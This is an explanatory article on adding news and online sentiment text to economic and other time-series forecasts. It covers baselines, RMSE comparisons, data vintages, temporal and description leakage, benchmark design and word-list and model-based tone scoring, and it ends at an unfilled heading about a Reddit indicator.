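# News Text and Online Sentiment as Predictors in Time-Series Forecasting, and How Their Gains Are Evaluated

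## What it means to add text to a forecast

Time-series forecasting means estimating future values of a quantity, such as a country's factory output or weekly count of flu cases, from a dated record of past values. The simplest methods use only that record. Since the 2000s, forecasters have also tried adding text from newspaper articles, social media posts, and search engine queries. Software converts the text into numbers, which go into a statistical model alongside the existing data, and the forecaster checks whether the forecasts become more accurate. This is difficult to check because forecasters usually have plenty of other information already, and much of what newspapers print repeats that information.

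The practice started in finance. Werner Antweiler and Murray Frank studied internet stock message boards in 2004, and in 2007 Paul Tetlock related the tone of a Wall Street Journal column to movements in the stock market. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from search queries, and the next year Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian circulated a study that used search volumes to estimate current economic figures. In 2011 Johan Bollen and colleagues reported that the mood of Twitter posts helped predict the Dow Jones index.

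### One forecast, step by step

Suppose that on Monday 2 November 2026 a forecaster wants to know how much US industrial production changed in October. That monthly change is the *target*, the series to be forecast. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) defines industrial production as the real output of manufacturing, mining, and the electric and gas utilities. In September it was 104.0 percent of its 2017 average.

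The Federal Reserve publishes its first estimate of a month's output around the 15th of the next month, and it had scheduled October's for 17 November. On 2 November, October is over but its official estimate is not yet out. An estimate made in this gap, or during the month itself, is a *nowcast*. (Some economists call it a backcast once the month has ended.) An estimate of next April's output made on the same day is a forecast in the everyday sense. It has a longer *horizon*, the time between the day of the forecast and the thing forecast. Studies measure the horizon differently. *Forecasting with Economic News* (Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, 2022) counts it in days back from the official release.

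The *information set* is everything the forecaster could have had on 2 November. It includes September's first estimate, a rise of 0.7 percent published on 16 October, and every article printed up to the morning of 2 November. It excludes the October employment report, which normally comes out in the first week of November. This omission matters because the Federal Reserve infers about 44 percent of the index, by value added, from production workers' hours, which come from the same survey as the employment report. A forecaster who waits a week can see a large part of the data behind the official figure, so a text feature can add much less.

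The numbers in the information set also change after publication. The first estimate of industrial production rests on about 78 percent of the source data, and the Federal Reserve revises it in each of the next five months. Between the first and fourth estimates, the monthly change moves by an average of 0.24 percentage point, ignoring sign (Federal Reserve, 2026). In four of the six months from April to September 2026, the whole reported change was smaller than that. For January 2026, an extreme case, the Federal Reserve's *Announcements* (2026) first reported a rise of 0.7 percent, but the June edition of its *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) showed a fall of 0.4 percent. A forecast of no change for that month would have been too low compared with the first estimate and too high compared with the June figure.

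Anyone testing a forecasting method on past years needs the *data vintage* for each forecast date, meaning the series as it stood that day, and has to choose which later release to score against. Barbaglia and colleagues gave their models the vintage for each forecast date and scored the forecasts against the second release.

### The regression without text and with it

The *baseline* is the forecast made without text. In its plainest form it is a regression on the target's own past:

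yₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the percentage change in month t, yₜ₋₁ is the previous month's change, and εₜ is the part of the change the equation doesn't explain. The forecaster estimates α and β from past data. If, for illustration, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the nowcast for October is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.24 percent.

Adding text means adding one term:

yₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + η xₜ + εₜ

The new variable xₜ is a *text feature*, a number computed from dated text. It might be a *tone score*, which says how positive or negative the text is. Tilly, Ebner and Livan (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting through news, emotions and narrative*, used a wider range of emotions, drawn from newspapers around the world, to forecast industrial production. Say that October's articles were one standard deviation gloomier than usual, so that xₜ = −1, and that η = 0.3. Leaving α and β as they were, the nowcast drops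 to −0.06 percent. (In practice all three coefficients are estimated together, and α and β would shift too.)

Official figures showed that industrial production fell 0.4 percent, so the gloomy text would have helped the forecast in this invented case. But utilities and mining caused the drop, while factory output rose 0.3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026). A tone score built from articles about manufacturing could have reflected factory conditions accurately and still pushed the forecast the wrong way.

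Forecasters looking months ahead don't have the news text for those months, whereas textbook regression, as in OTexts' *Regression models*, usually treats the predictors as known for all past and future dates. One solution is to regress the target several months ahead directly on today's text. *Making text count* (Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues, 2022) does this for the United Kingdom with articles from the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the Daily Mail, forecasting three, six and nine months ahead.

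η is the difference in the forecast associated with a one-unit difference in tone, holding the other predictors in the equation fixed. If the equation leaves out a variable that moves with the news, such as a measure of financial stress, η will absorb part of that variable's effect. Barbaglia and colleagues therefore added three published indexes of economic and financial conditions to past output in their baseline. One index condenses 85 monthly series and another condenses 105 financial series. They then ran an automatic selection of predictors twice, once for variables that predict the target and once for variables that predict the tone score, and kept every variable that either run selected. The second run catches variables that the first might drop but whose absence would distort η.

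Even a well-estimated η describes only the data used to fit it, and when researchers try many tone scores and horizons, some will fit the past by luck. An *out-of-sample test* guards against this by evaluating forecasts on periods that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Barbaglia and colleagues had news from 1980 onward and made their test forecasts for 2002 to 2019. For industrial production, three of their six tone scores (on manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment) improved on the baseline at the 10 percent significance level with all horizons taken together, but the score for news about "the economy" did not.

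### Prediction without causation

Forecasters call a text feature an *exogenous predictor*, meaning only that it comes from outside the target's own history. The term misleads people because "exogenous" has a stronger meaning elsewhere in economics, roughly that the variable is unrelated to everything the equation leaves out, and news plainly doesn't meet that standard.

A variable can help forecast an outcome without causing it. *Correlation, causation and forecasting* gives the textbook example of ice-cream sales, which forecast drownings at a beach resort reasonably well because hot days increase both. News has the same problem, and it also reacts to the target. The EconoTimes story appeared on the day of the official release, with the official number in its headline. A tone score for November would count that story as gloomy news, so some of the correlation between tone and output comes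 from output affecting tone.

Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2020), in *Measuring News Sentiment*, isolated the part of their monthly news index that current and past economic activity and the index's own past could not explain, and traced how the economy moved afterward. After an unexplained improvement in tone, industrial production rose gradually over the next twelve months. This deals with tone that merely echoes measured output, but it doesn't settle whether better tone caused the rise. Cheerful coverage may have led people to spend more, or reporters may have picked up on orders and hiring plans that would have raised output anyway.

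Turrell and colleagues allow that text may reflect new information faster than the statistics do, or may itself change the economy by changing people's mood. Text can help a forecast in either case, but a government could raise output through better headlines only if the second explanation is true.

### Measuring the gain

The usual measure of accuracy is the *root mean squared error*, or RMSE. Take the error for each period (the actual value minus the forecast), square it, average the squares, and take the square root:

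RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The result is in the units of the target. Because of the squaring, large misses dominate it, and the 2026 figures show how strongly. Take the crudest possible baseline, which predicts for each month the change of the month before. In the Federal Reserve's October release the changes from April to September are 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 percent. The errors for May to September are then −0.7, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0.6, and the RMSE is 0.42 percentage point. May and September account for nearly all of it. (The calculation cheats a little, since it uses revised figures that no forecaster had at the time.)

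*Relative RMSE* is the text model's RMSE divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the text model did better. Suppose a text model made the same errors as this baseline except in September, which it forecast perfectly. Its RMSE would be 0.32 and its relative RMSE 0.77, a 23 percent improvement that comes entirely from one month. Gains in real studies can also be concentrated in certain periods. Turrell and colleagues found that text improved forecasts mainly in times of stress, and Barbaglia and colleagues describe the advantage of their news-based forecasts as episodic. Forecasters use formal tests to judge whether a ratio below 1 could be luck, but they also need to check when the gains occurred.

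A gain in accuracy can also reflect differences between the two models other than the text. In one example from Turrell and colleagues, the baseline regression for UK unemployment six months ahead used one past value and had an RMSE of 0.43. Adding a simple count-based text feature, with no other change, lowered the RMSE to 0.36, a relative RMSE of 0.84. In another example, for GDP three months ahead, the RMSE fell from 1.19 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.67. But the baseline was a linear regression and the second model was a neural network using thousands of word frequencies, so some of the larger gain may come from the network. Isolating the effect of the text requires running the same method with and without it, which Turrell and colleagues also did.

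The choice of baseline matters most. Beating a regression on past values shows that the text contains some information about the target, but the forecaster may already have had that information from other predictors. The *incremental gain* from text is the accuracy it adds to a model that already includes the other available predictors, and it can disappear even when text beats the simpler baseline. When Turrell and colleagues compared simple text measures with a regression on one past value, the text measures often did better. The simple measures lost their advantage when the baseline also included two summary factors drawn from 33 series on output, trade, jobs, prices and business and household expectations. Their machine-learning models, which could assign weights to thousands of individual terms, kept an advantage over this richer baseline.

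### Why text might help, and why it might not

According to *Causal models and predictors*, a useful predictor is available early enough, doesn't cost too much, and improves the forecast. Text meets the first condition. Newspapers come out daily, while official statistics come out weeks late and sometimes much later. During the US government shutdown of 2025, the Federal Reserve had to postpone its September figure for industrial production from 17 October to 3 December. The October and November figures came out together on 23 December. During the delay, forecasters had no new official figure for industrial production but could still read the news.

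Text also records events before any statistic does. In the autumn of 2025, a fire at an aluminum plant disrupted US vehicle production. The disruption was so large that the Federal Reserve later treated October and November as outliers when estimating the industry's seasonal patterns. A reporter can describe a fire the next morning, but the production figures show only an unexplained drop weeks later.

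News text also contains information about what people expect and what they are paying attention to. Articles report the views of executives, officials and analysts about the months ahead, and households form some of their own expectations by reading them. The amount of coverage can be informative too. Barbaglia and colleagues add up sentiment scores over all relevant sentences in a day, so their index for the financial sector fell to extreme lows in 2008 and 2009 both because the coverage was negative and because there was so much of it.

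Several studies suggest that text helps more with forecasts further ahead than with nowcasts, although speed is the reason people give most often for using it. Barbaglia and colleagues found that at the shortest horizons official data provided most of the predictive power for nearly all their targets, while news tone still helped further ahead. *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (2024) reports the same pattern for five countries, with a baseline that already included economic indicators and confidence surveys. The models in *News-based forecasts of macroeconomic indicators* (2018) beat the benchmarks for industrial production at three to twelve months ahead. A plausible explanation is that in ordinary times other fast data leave text little to add to the nowcast, while the expectations reported in articles are more useful at horizons where last month's output is a poor predictor.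 If so, speed would matter mainly when the official data stop, as they did in 2025.

The main argument against adding text to a forecast is that it is redundant. Some articles repeat published figures, as the EconoTimes story did, and the headline adds nothing to a model that already has the figure. Others describe price movements that have already happened. Shapiro and colleagues illustrate their scoring with several articles, including a Washington Post report from July 1999, "Stocks Surge to Records", which both the human raters and the model scored as positive. The report described that day's closing prices, which any forecaster could have obtained directly from the market.

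Text can also duplicate surveys, which ask people directly how they think the economy is doing. Surveys cost more than counting words and tend to come out monthly, with a lag of two weeks or more, but they measure much the same thing. The news index of Shapiro and colleagues had a correlation of 58 percent with the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index over 1980 to 2015, and of 74 percent after 2005, so the overlap seems to have grown. News printed since the last Michigan release helped predict the next one, but it only raised the share of variation explained from 90.9 to 91.9 percent, because the previous survey value already accounted for nearly all of it. The overlap is still incomplete, since industrial production rose after news tone improved even when Shapiro and colleagues held current and past survey values fixed.

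## Collecting text and establishing when it was available

Text can improve a forecast only if it is available before the forecast is made. Live forecasting meets this condition automatically. Testing a method on past years is harder because the researcher has to work out what a forecaster could have read on each date, often from an archive assembled much later.

### Where the text comes from

Newspaper archives cover long periods. Turrell and colleagues took 528,157 articles from Factiva, Dow Jones's subscription archive, going back to 1990. They kept only the first release of each article. This is sensible because newspapers correct and extend their stories, and a later version can contain facts that readers didn't have on the original date. Newswires such as Reuters sell the same story to many newspapers, so a forecaster who collects the papers instead of subscribing to the wire gets the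 story later and in many copies.

The Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) is a public dataset with much wider coverage. When Tilly and colleagues used it for the years 2015 to 2020, it covered news in 65 languages, updated every 15 minutes, and scored each article for more than 2,300 emotions and themes. It links to the articles but doesn't include their text. Tilly and colleagues checked 100 articles by hand and found that GDELT's software tends to detect themes that aren't there. In a random sample of about five million items, over 60 percent had nothing to do with growth or inflation. A filter trained on 1,000 hand-labeled articles cut that share to about 5 percent. The filter learned only from pages that had stayed online, because articles with dead links had to be skipped.

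X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit carry posts by ordinary users, which can appear within seconds of an event. The posts show what people chose to say, unfiltered by a reporter, but they cover only the people who post. The licence matters as much as the price, because a forecaster who is allowed to read posts but not store them can't show later what the data looked like on the day of the forecast.

### How an index can move when opinion hasn't

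The mix of outlets is the easiest problem to overlook. In Turrell and colleagues' collection of articles from three newspapers, the Guardian supplied 55 percent of the articles but had only 7 percent of the papers' combined circulation in 2018. The Daily Mail supplied 19 percent of the articles and had 64 percent of the circulation. An average over all articles therefore mostly reflects the Guardian.

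The Daily Mirror also joins the collection in March 1995, five years after the other two papers. Suppose the average tone is always −0.2 for the Guardian, 0 for the Mail and +0.3 for the Mirror. At the papers' average monthly output (828, 281 and 492 articles), the index rises from −0.15 to −0.01 when the Mirror arrives, even though no paper has changed its tone. Measuring each paper against its own past average removes the jump, and Turrell and colleagues computed their measures for each paper separately.

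Duplicates have a similar effect. If 50 articles in a day are positive and 50 negative, the balance is zero. If 20 papers also reprint one negative wire story, the balance falls to −0.17. Deleting the copies isn't always right, because the reprints show that 20 editors thought the story important. A forecaster might instead count the story once for tone and record the number of copies as a separate feature. Duplicates can also make a test unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) lists near-duplicates among the reasons accuracy looks too high when researchers split articles into training and test sets at random instead of by date. A random split can put copies of an article in both sets, so the model is tested on an article after being trained on a copy of it and its outcome.

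Social media adds deletions and bots. Say that on 1 May users write 600 complaints about the economy and 400 approving posts, a balance of −0.2. A year later, 150 of the complaints have disappeared, and a researcher who collects the posts then gets −0.06. If bots had added 300 approving posts on the day, the balance would have been +0.08. Cleaning up afterward creates a new problem: if the platform removes those bots in June, the cleaned archive gives a figure for 1 May that no forecaster could have computed on 1 May. The remedy is to save posts as they arrive, with the time of collection. (Search data need the same care, since Google Trends works from a sample of searches and can return different figures for the same week on different days.)

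### Dating a forecast made on 1 May

Suppose a forecaster in New York wants to nowcast April's change in US industrial production at 9 a.m. on Friday 1 May 2026. On the usual schedule, the latest official figure is for March, published in mid-April, so yₜ₋₁ in the baseline regression is March's change.

The test should use the mid-April edition for the whole series. That edition contains the first estimate for March, the second for February and the third for January. The June edition, in which January's rise had become a fall, did not exist on 1 May, so a test that uses it may credit the forecaster with information from later revisions. Even in the mid-April edition, the older months have gone through all their monthly revisions and March has gone through none, so the forecaster estimates β mostly on revised data and then multiplies it by the unrevised March figure.

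A forecast made at 9 a.m. on 1 May can use any article that appeared before then, but April's tone score should cover the same period as the monthly scores the model was trained on. If those were averages over whole calendar months, the April average should run from 1 to 30 April and exclude articles from the morning of 1 May. To include those articles, a forecaster has to extend the window by the same nine hours for every past month too.

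Ignoring time zones can put an article on the wrong side of the cut-off. If a forecast is made at 9 a.m. in New York on 1 May, it is already 10 p.m. in Tokyo. An article stamped 9:30 p.m. in Tokyo came out half an hour before the forecast, and one stamped 9:30 a.m. in New York came out half an hour after it. Software that ignores time zones would put them in the opposite order. If the archive gives only dates, the forecaster can use articles dated up to 30 April, because that day has ended everywhere by 8 a.m. in New York.

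For daily stock prices, the cut-off is the close of trading. If the market closes at 4 p.m., an article published at 4:30 p.m. can't be used to forecast that day's closing price, and may well report it. If that day is a Friday, the article and everything published over the weekend would go into the forecast for Monday.

### Event, publication and crawl dates

An article has at least three dates: when the event happened, when the publisher published it, and when a crawler (a program that collects web pages) saved a copy. The invented items below show how these dates differ for the 1 May forecast.

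| Item | Event | Published | Crawled | Usable at 9 a.m. on 1 May? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire stops a car plant | 28 April | 29 April | 29 April | Yes |
| Steelmaker describes April's orders | April | 30 April | 3 May | Only if the forecaster reads the paper directly |
| Official output figure for March | March | mid-April | mid-April | Yes |
| Official output figure for April | April | mid-May | mid-May | No |

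The event date should not be used, because it would let in the last item. The publication date would be ideal, but publishers' dates are not always reliable. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) assembled 17.4 million English articles that the Common Crawl News project had collected between June 2024 and September 2025. Publishers' dates for these articles ran from 1995 to 2029, so Lu and Zhang used the crawl date instead. This is a cautious choice, because a text must have existed by the time a crawler saved it, but it makes a ten-year-old article look like fresh news if the crawler first finds it today.

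Many researchers now have a language model search the web for relevant events, and these searches often get dates wrong. In *LEAF*, a forecasting benchmark, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had 47 specialists check 500 cases. The automated search had the right publication date in 305 cases and let in information from after the forecast date in 43. Tan and colleagues then added two fact-checking models and kept an event only if both agreed on its release date and on whether it was true. That raised the number of correct dates to 405 and cut the leaks to 8, but it also removed 24 percent of the weather events and 73 percent of the commodity events. Five of the eight remaining leaks were off by a single day, which Tan and colleagues consider minor for forecasts three and seven days ahead. That seems fair for the seven-day forecasts, but one day is a third of the three-day forecast period.

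### Temporal leakage and description leakage

*Temporal leakage* occurs when a forecast uses text from after the forecast date. For example, a researcher searching in 2027 for articles about US factories in April 2026 might find a 20 May article describing April as a weak month and file it under April. *Description leakage* occurs when the text contains the value to be predicted. For example, a researcher might file a mid-May headline giving April's output figure under April.

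That headline leaks in both ways, but description leakage can also happen with correctly dated text. Suppose a study allows for delays in official statistics by withholding the March figure from all its models on 1 May, but gives the text model April's newspapers, which printed that figure in mid-April. The text model will beat the baseline, but only because the study withheld a figure that every real forecaster had.

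Leakage can also enter after the text has been dated, when researchers turn it into features. Turrell and colleagues warn against choosing words by their frequency in the whole archive, which would select a term such as "sub-prime" for its use in a crisis that had not yet happened at the earlier forecast dates. A word list written after the crisis that includes "Dodd-Frank" has the same problem. Turrell and colleagues took their 9,660 terms from existing dictionaries, independently of the articles. Language models can also introduce leakage, since a model may have learned the outcome from later text in its training data, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains.

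Summaries can leak the outcome more subtly. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to condense the text for each forecasting example into a short event description and to write out the reasoning toward a forecast. The model was given the actual future values while writing the reasoning and was told not to quote them. That is defensible for training material, but the forecasting model reads the event description as input. If the annotating model also had the future values when it condensed the text, it could have selected the facts that turned out to matter.

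### Fidel-TS and its choice of weather text

In *Fidel-TS*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a benchmark without these leaks. They mainly criticize Time-MMD, a 2024 collection that pairs numerical series from nine domains with text that an automated agent retrieved from the web. They argue that such a search brings in documents from after the forecast date, such as later financial reports (they call this causal leakage), and descriptions of the trend the model has to predict. They also object that most of the series are monthly or weekly and many have only a few hundred observations. Their evidence for leakage is mainly how the agent gathered the text, but Tan and colleagues measured a leakage rate of nearly 9 percent for unchecked searches, which suggests the worry is realistic. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also identifies leakage as a problem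 across existing benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues left out news because it is hard to date and likely to cause leakage. They used weather text instead and, for one dataset, a log of control events such as the scheduled occupation of a room. Weather affects electricity and traffic but isn't affected by them, so a weather forecast can't be derived from the target. Their rule is stricter than one that only excludes text unavailable to the forecaster. They would exclude "Expect high power usage tomorrow due to cold wave" as description leakage, although a real forecaster could use it if a grid operator published it before the cut-off.

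The six datasets cover solar panels in Calgary, renewable power in Germany, a weather station in Jena, traffic speeds in New York, the California grid, and rooms in a university building in San Diego. FIATS is a forecasting model that uses text. Xu and colleagues tested it with the correct text, with text from random other times, and with no text. The table gives relative RMSE for forecasts one day ahead, calculated from their squared errors. Its last column compares FIATS with the most accurate of eight models that use only numbers.

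| Dataset | Against FIATS without text | Against FIATS with random text | Against the best numerical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary solar | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| German renewables | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Jena weather station | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The random text is a *placebo text*, and since it helped little or not at all, the content of the correct text must account for most of the gain. But FIATS without text is a weaker model than the best numerical one, so comparing against it overstates the text's value. The last column is the fairer measure of what a forecaster would gain, and for Jena that gain is only 3 percent.

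The text's relevance mattered as much as its timing. In one-hour-ahead forecasts for the San Diego rooms, RMSE relative to the best numerical model was 0.91 with the control events and 1.24 with outdoor weather, which is unsurprising because the rooms are air-conditioned. Text also made forecasts worse for the California grid, where the ratio was 1.14 a day ahead. Xu and colleagues suspect that several of the grid's 20 series, such as nuclear output, have little to do with the weather.

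General-purpose language models did worse than FIATS on nearly every task they completed. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier benchmarks let language models read the answer in the text. That may be right, but Fidel-TS also has longer inputs and forecasts, and several of the models often failed to return a forecast in the required format.

The benchmark uses weather text, which lacks much of what makes news interesting to a forecaster, such as reports of unexpected events like factory fires and of what executives expect to sell. It therefore can't show whether news helps forecast output, elections or disease.

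The date a weather report describes can differ from the date it was issued. In Fidel-TS, the weather text covers the whole forecast period, which runs up to 30 days. A forecaster on 1 May can have a good weather forecast for 2 May but not for 30 May. If the text for 30 May comes from a forecast issued on 29 May, or from the weather observed that day, using it in a forecast made on 1 May is temporal leakage. This would affect the one-day results less than the monthly ones, because real next-day weather forecasts are accurate.

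The numerical models in the comparison also had no weather forecast, so their disadvantage shows the value of weather information in any form. Grid operators already get temperature, cloud cover and rainfall forecasts as numbers. Testing whether the sentences add anything would require giving the baseline those numbers too.

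## Scoring the tone of text and building an index

To use dated articles in a regression, a forecaster has to score the tone of each piece of text and then combine the scores into one value per day or month. Researchers argue mostly about the scoring, but the way they combine the scores can change the sign of the result.

### Counting words from a list

The oldest method uses a list of positive words and a list of negative words. Software counts how many of each an article contains, and the usual score is

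net tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words

A 200-word article with 4 positive and 10 negative words scores −0.03. Anyone can check the result by hand, and the method is fast enough to run on millions of articles. But it ignores word order and what the words refer to.

The General Inquirer, a Harvard dictionary of general English, labels 3,626 words as positive or negative. Some of its negative words, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", are neutral in business writing. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald therefore built a finance list in 2011 from words in US companies' annual reports. The 2014 version has 2,707 words.

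Shapiro and colleagues had 15 research assistants rate 800 newspaper articles from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then checked how well different word lists reproduced the ratings. The table gives rank correlations, which would be 1 if a list's scores put the articles in the same order as the raters' scores. The Hu-Liu list comes from online reviews.

| List | Words | Rank correlation | With a negation rule |
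|---|---|---|---|
| General Inquirer | 3,626 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Loughran-McDonald | 2,707 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hu-Liu | 6,786 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Loughran-McDonald and Hu-Liu | 8,453 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| All three | 9,570 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The two best plus a new news list | 50,754 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Covering more words does not help if a list scores them wrongly for the subject. The Loughran-McDonald finance list covers only 2.8 percent of the words in the news articles, but it did far better than the General Inquirer, which covers 6.4 percent. Adding the General Inquirer to the other two lists made the result worse.

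Shapiro and colleagues made the new list themselves. They labeled every sentence in 238,685 articles as positive, neutral or negative with an existing word-based tool, and scored each word by the sentences it appeared in. Their formula simplifies to

S(w) = log [ p(w | positive) / p(w | negative) ]

where p(w | positive) is how common word w is in positive sentences. A word twice as common in positive sentences as in negative ones gets log 2, or 0.69, before they rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1. This gives a score to every word in the collection, but it also passes on the mistakes of the tool that labeled the sentences. With the negation rule, the new list raised the correlation only from 0.486 to 0.491, which is not a statistically significant improvement.

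### Negation and choosing a subject

The negation rule in the table reverses a word's score if one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not". Vader, a scoring tool designed for social media, multiplies the score by −0.74 instead of −1, because "not good" is milder than "bad". It also adjusts for capital letters, exclamation marks, the word "but", and modifiers such as "very". These rules still miss many cases. For example, in "the bank does not expect a very strong recovery", "not" comes four words before "strong", so a three-word rule scores "strong" as positive.

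*Aspect-based scoring* deals with articles that cover several subjects. Barbaglia and colleagues choose a term such as "economy", use software to work out the grammar of each sentence containing it, and score only the words that relate to the term. One of their examples, from the Wall Street Journal in 2016, includes "the U.S. economy is becoming more vulnerable to the global slowdown". Their dictionary scores "vulnerable" as negative and "more" as positive, so adding the two would make the sentence look milder. Their method instead makes the score more negative, because "vulnerable" describes "economy" and "more" modifies "vulnerable".

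Separating subjects can also help correct scoring errors. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that "lower inflation" is usually good news and "lower growth" is bad. A dictionary with one fixed score for "lower" gets one of them wrong. The regression can correct this by estimating coefficients with different signs for inflation and growth, but only if the forecaster keeps them in separate indexes.

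### Classifiers and prompted models

FinBERT is a version of Google's BERT language model that Dogu Araci fine-tuned (trained further) in 2019 to classify financial text. It gives each passage a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. Because it processes the words together, it can in principle distinguish "lower inflation" from "lower growth". It accepts only about 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so Mavillonio and colleagues ran it on one sentence at a time, which loses context between sentences. For example, "Analysts had expected worse" may be good news, but a reader needs the previous sentence to know what happened.

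A forecaster can also instruct a general-purpose language model to score tone. In *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Wagner and Metzler did this with more than eight million Reddit posts about investing. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a short guide to slang such as "diamond hands" and asked for a tone label, a confidence score, a topic and the assets mentioned. FinBERT labeled many more of the posts neutral than GPT-5.1 did, which Wagner and Metzler attribute to irony, slang and emojis.

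Wagner and Metzler conclude that the GPT labels are more accurate. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. FinBERT was given only the titles of the posts, while GPT-5.1 was also given the text. The older GPT-4o was given only titles and still labeled fewer posts neutral than FinBERT did, but this does not necessarily mean its labels were better. Wagner and Metzler inspected a small number of posts by hand and did not report a comparison with human ratings.

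They did test whether GPT-5.1 gives the same answer twice. They had it label 73,669 posts ten more times, and the tone matched the original label 88.9 percent of the time. Nearly all the disagreements involved the neutral label, and only about 0.5 percent of the comparisons switched between positive and negative. The labels are fairly stable, then, although a model can also be consistently wrong. A forecaster should save the labels as they are made, since a second run would change about one in nine. (Labels for old posts also carry the risk of leakage from the model's training data.)

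### One sentence, several scores

In December 1991 the San Francisco Chronicle wrote that the "drop in mortgage rates is one of the most welcome changes" to come from the Federal Reserve's rate cuts. Human raters gave the article the top score of 5. All three word lists in Shapiro and colleagues' comparison, as well as their best model, scored it as negative.

The next table shows how each method would probably treat that sentence, assuming a dictionary that scores "drop" as −1 and "welcome" as +1.

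| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List containing only "drop" | Counts −1 | Negative |
| List containing both words | Adds −1 and +1 | Zero |
| Either list with a negation rule | Finds no negation | Unchanged |
| Aspect-based, subject "mortgage rates" | Links "drop" to the rates | Negative, unless it also links "welcome" |
| Aspect-based, subject "economy" | Doesn't find the subject | No score |
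| FinBERT | Classifies the sentence as a whole | Probably positive |
| Prompted model, asked about homeowners | Applies the instruction | Positive |
| Prompted model, asked about mortgage investors | Applies the instruction | Probably negative |

The last two rows are both reasonable, because the same article also warned that investors in mortgages would earn less. Someone forecasting house sales needs a different answer from someone forecasting lenders' profits, and only the prompted model lets them ask in plain words for the one they want.

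### From articles to an index

Suppose that three articles appear on the same day.

| Article | Words | Positive words | Negative words | Net tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 10 | −0.03 |
| B | 500 | 12 | 7 | +0.01 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 3 | −0.02 |

If each article counts equally, the day's score is (−0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02) / 3 = −0.0133. If each word counts equally, there are 17 positive and 20 negative words out of 800, and the score is −3/800 = −0.00375. The second score is less than a third as negative because the longest article is the only one with a positive score. If article B had four more positive words, the equal-weighted score would still be negative (−0.0107), but the word-weighted score would be positive (+0.00125).

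Neither average is correct in general. Equal weights count every article the same, however short, while word weights let a long feature outweigh several brief news stories. Adding up the scores instead, as Barbaglia and colleagues do with sentences, makes the index depend on the amount of coverage as well as its tone.

An article's score also depends on how the formula treats neutral text. If FinBERT finds 6 positive, 2 negative and 42 neutral sentences, dividing the difference between the positive and negative counts by all sentences gives 4/50 = 0.08, while dividing it by only the positive and negative sentences gives 4/8 = 0.5. An article with one positive sentence and 49 neutral ones scores 0.02 by the first formula and 1, the maximum, by the second, so the second can change sharply when most of the text is neutral. Mavillonio and colleagues tried six formulas, and the resulting daily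 indexes had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another and about 0.77 with indexes built from word lists.

Shapiro and colleagues let a regression do the averaging:

sₐ = fₜ + fⱼₚ + εₐ

Here sₐ is the score of article a, fₜ is an effect for the month, and fⱼₚ is an effect for the newspaper and the type of article (editorial or ordinary news). The month effects form the index, and the newspaper effects keep changes in the mix of outlets from moving it. For a historical forecasting test, though, the regression has to be re-estimated at each forecast date, because otherwise a newspaper's tone in 2015 helps determine the index for 1990.

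### Smoothing, engagement and standardizing

Daily indexes are noisy, so researchers often smooth them with a moving average. With a seven-day average, a one-day jump of 0.7 appears as a rise of 0.1 that lasts a week, and a permanent change takes a week to show fully. In forecasting, the average has to cover the current day and the six before it. A centered average, which covers the current day and three days on either side, looks better on a chart because its turning points line up with events, but it uses three days of data that a forecaster doesn't have yet.

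On social media, researchers can give more weight to posts that people noticed. Wagner and Metzler weight each post by

w = ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + comments)

where the score is upvotes minus downvotes. A post with a score of 1,000 and 200 comments gets a weight of 12.2, about 18 times that of a post with a score of 1 and no comments (0.69). Using the raw totals, it would count 1,200 times as much. A post with no engagement gets a weight of zero and drops out.

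But votes and comments keep arriving after a post is published. If someone predicts a rally on Monday and the market rises on Tuesday, readers may upvote the post on Wednesday. In an archive saved later, those votes give Monday's post extra weight because its prediction came true. Wagner and Metzler acknowledge this and report that their main results hold without the weights. A forecaster using engagement needs the counts as they stood at the time of the forecast.

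Standardizing expresses a score as a number of standard deviations from its usual level, which makes different sources comparable. If today's tone is −0.10, and tone over the past year averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, today is 2 standard deviations below normal. If a crisis follows, the average over the whole archive might become −0.02 and the standard deviation 0.10, which would put the same day only 0.8 standard deviations below normal. A rule that warns of trouble at −1.5 would have given a warning at the time, but not in a test that standardized scores over the whole archive.

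In an ordinary regression with a single tone score, this mistake is harmless because subtracting one constant and dividing by another changes the coefficients but not the forecasts. It matters when the forecaster uses a cut-off, a method that penalizes large coefficients, or a combination of several standardized series. In the last case, the later data affect the weight of each series.

Wagner and Metzler's indicator is a combination of this kind. They add up the weights of each day's positive posts and standardize the total using its mean and standard deviation over the previous 365 days. They do the same for the negative posts, then subtract the negative score from the positive one. If positive posts are 1.5 standard deviations above normal and negative posts are 0.5 above, the indicator is +1. Using the previous year avoids look-ahead bias. It also means that after a year of negative posts,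 the same level of negativity counts as normal.

### Whether the Reddit indicator predicts the market

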